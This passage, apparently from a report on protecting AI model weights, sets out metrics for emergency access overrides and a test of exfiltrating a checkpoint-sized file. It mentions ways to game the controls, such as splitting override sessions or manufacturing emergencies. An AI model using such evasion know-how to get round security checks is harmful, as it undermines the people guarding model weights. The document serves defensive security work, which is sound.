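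Time to closure runs from the moment an override opens until the last permission has ended, staff have replaced the exposed keys, and the reviewer has signed off. A company should report the longest case as well as the median. If it closed 23 of last year's 24 overrides within a day but left one open for 41 days, the median would be no more than a day and would hide the override an intruder had the most time to find. Engineers could also shorten the measured time by closing an override and immediately opening another, so the company should add together the sessions that belong to the same incident.

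Two other measures help to detect manufactured emergencies. One is the share of overrides in which the user had recently changed the system that failed. The other is how often each person's shifts coincide with overrides. A reviewer can use these measures to decide where to look first, but neither proves anything alone, since the engineer who handles the least reliable servers will naturally score high on both.

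The company should also test the route. NIST's catalogue, as reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. A tester could open an emergency session and try to send out a file of random numbers the size of a checkpoint. The company should record how many gigabytes left before somebody stopped the transfer, and whether the tester's access still worked the next day. At 10 megabits per second, if an alert went off after 1 gigabyte and the team took 30 minutes to stop the transfer, 3.25 gigabytes would get out, about 5% of a compressed 1-terabyte model.
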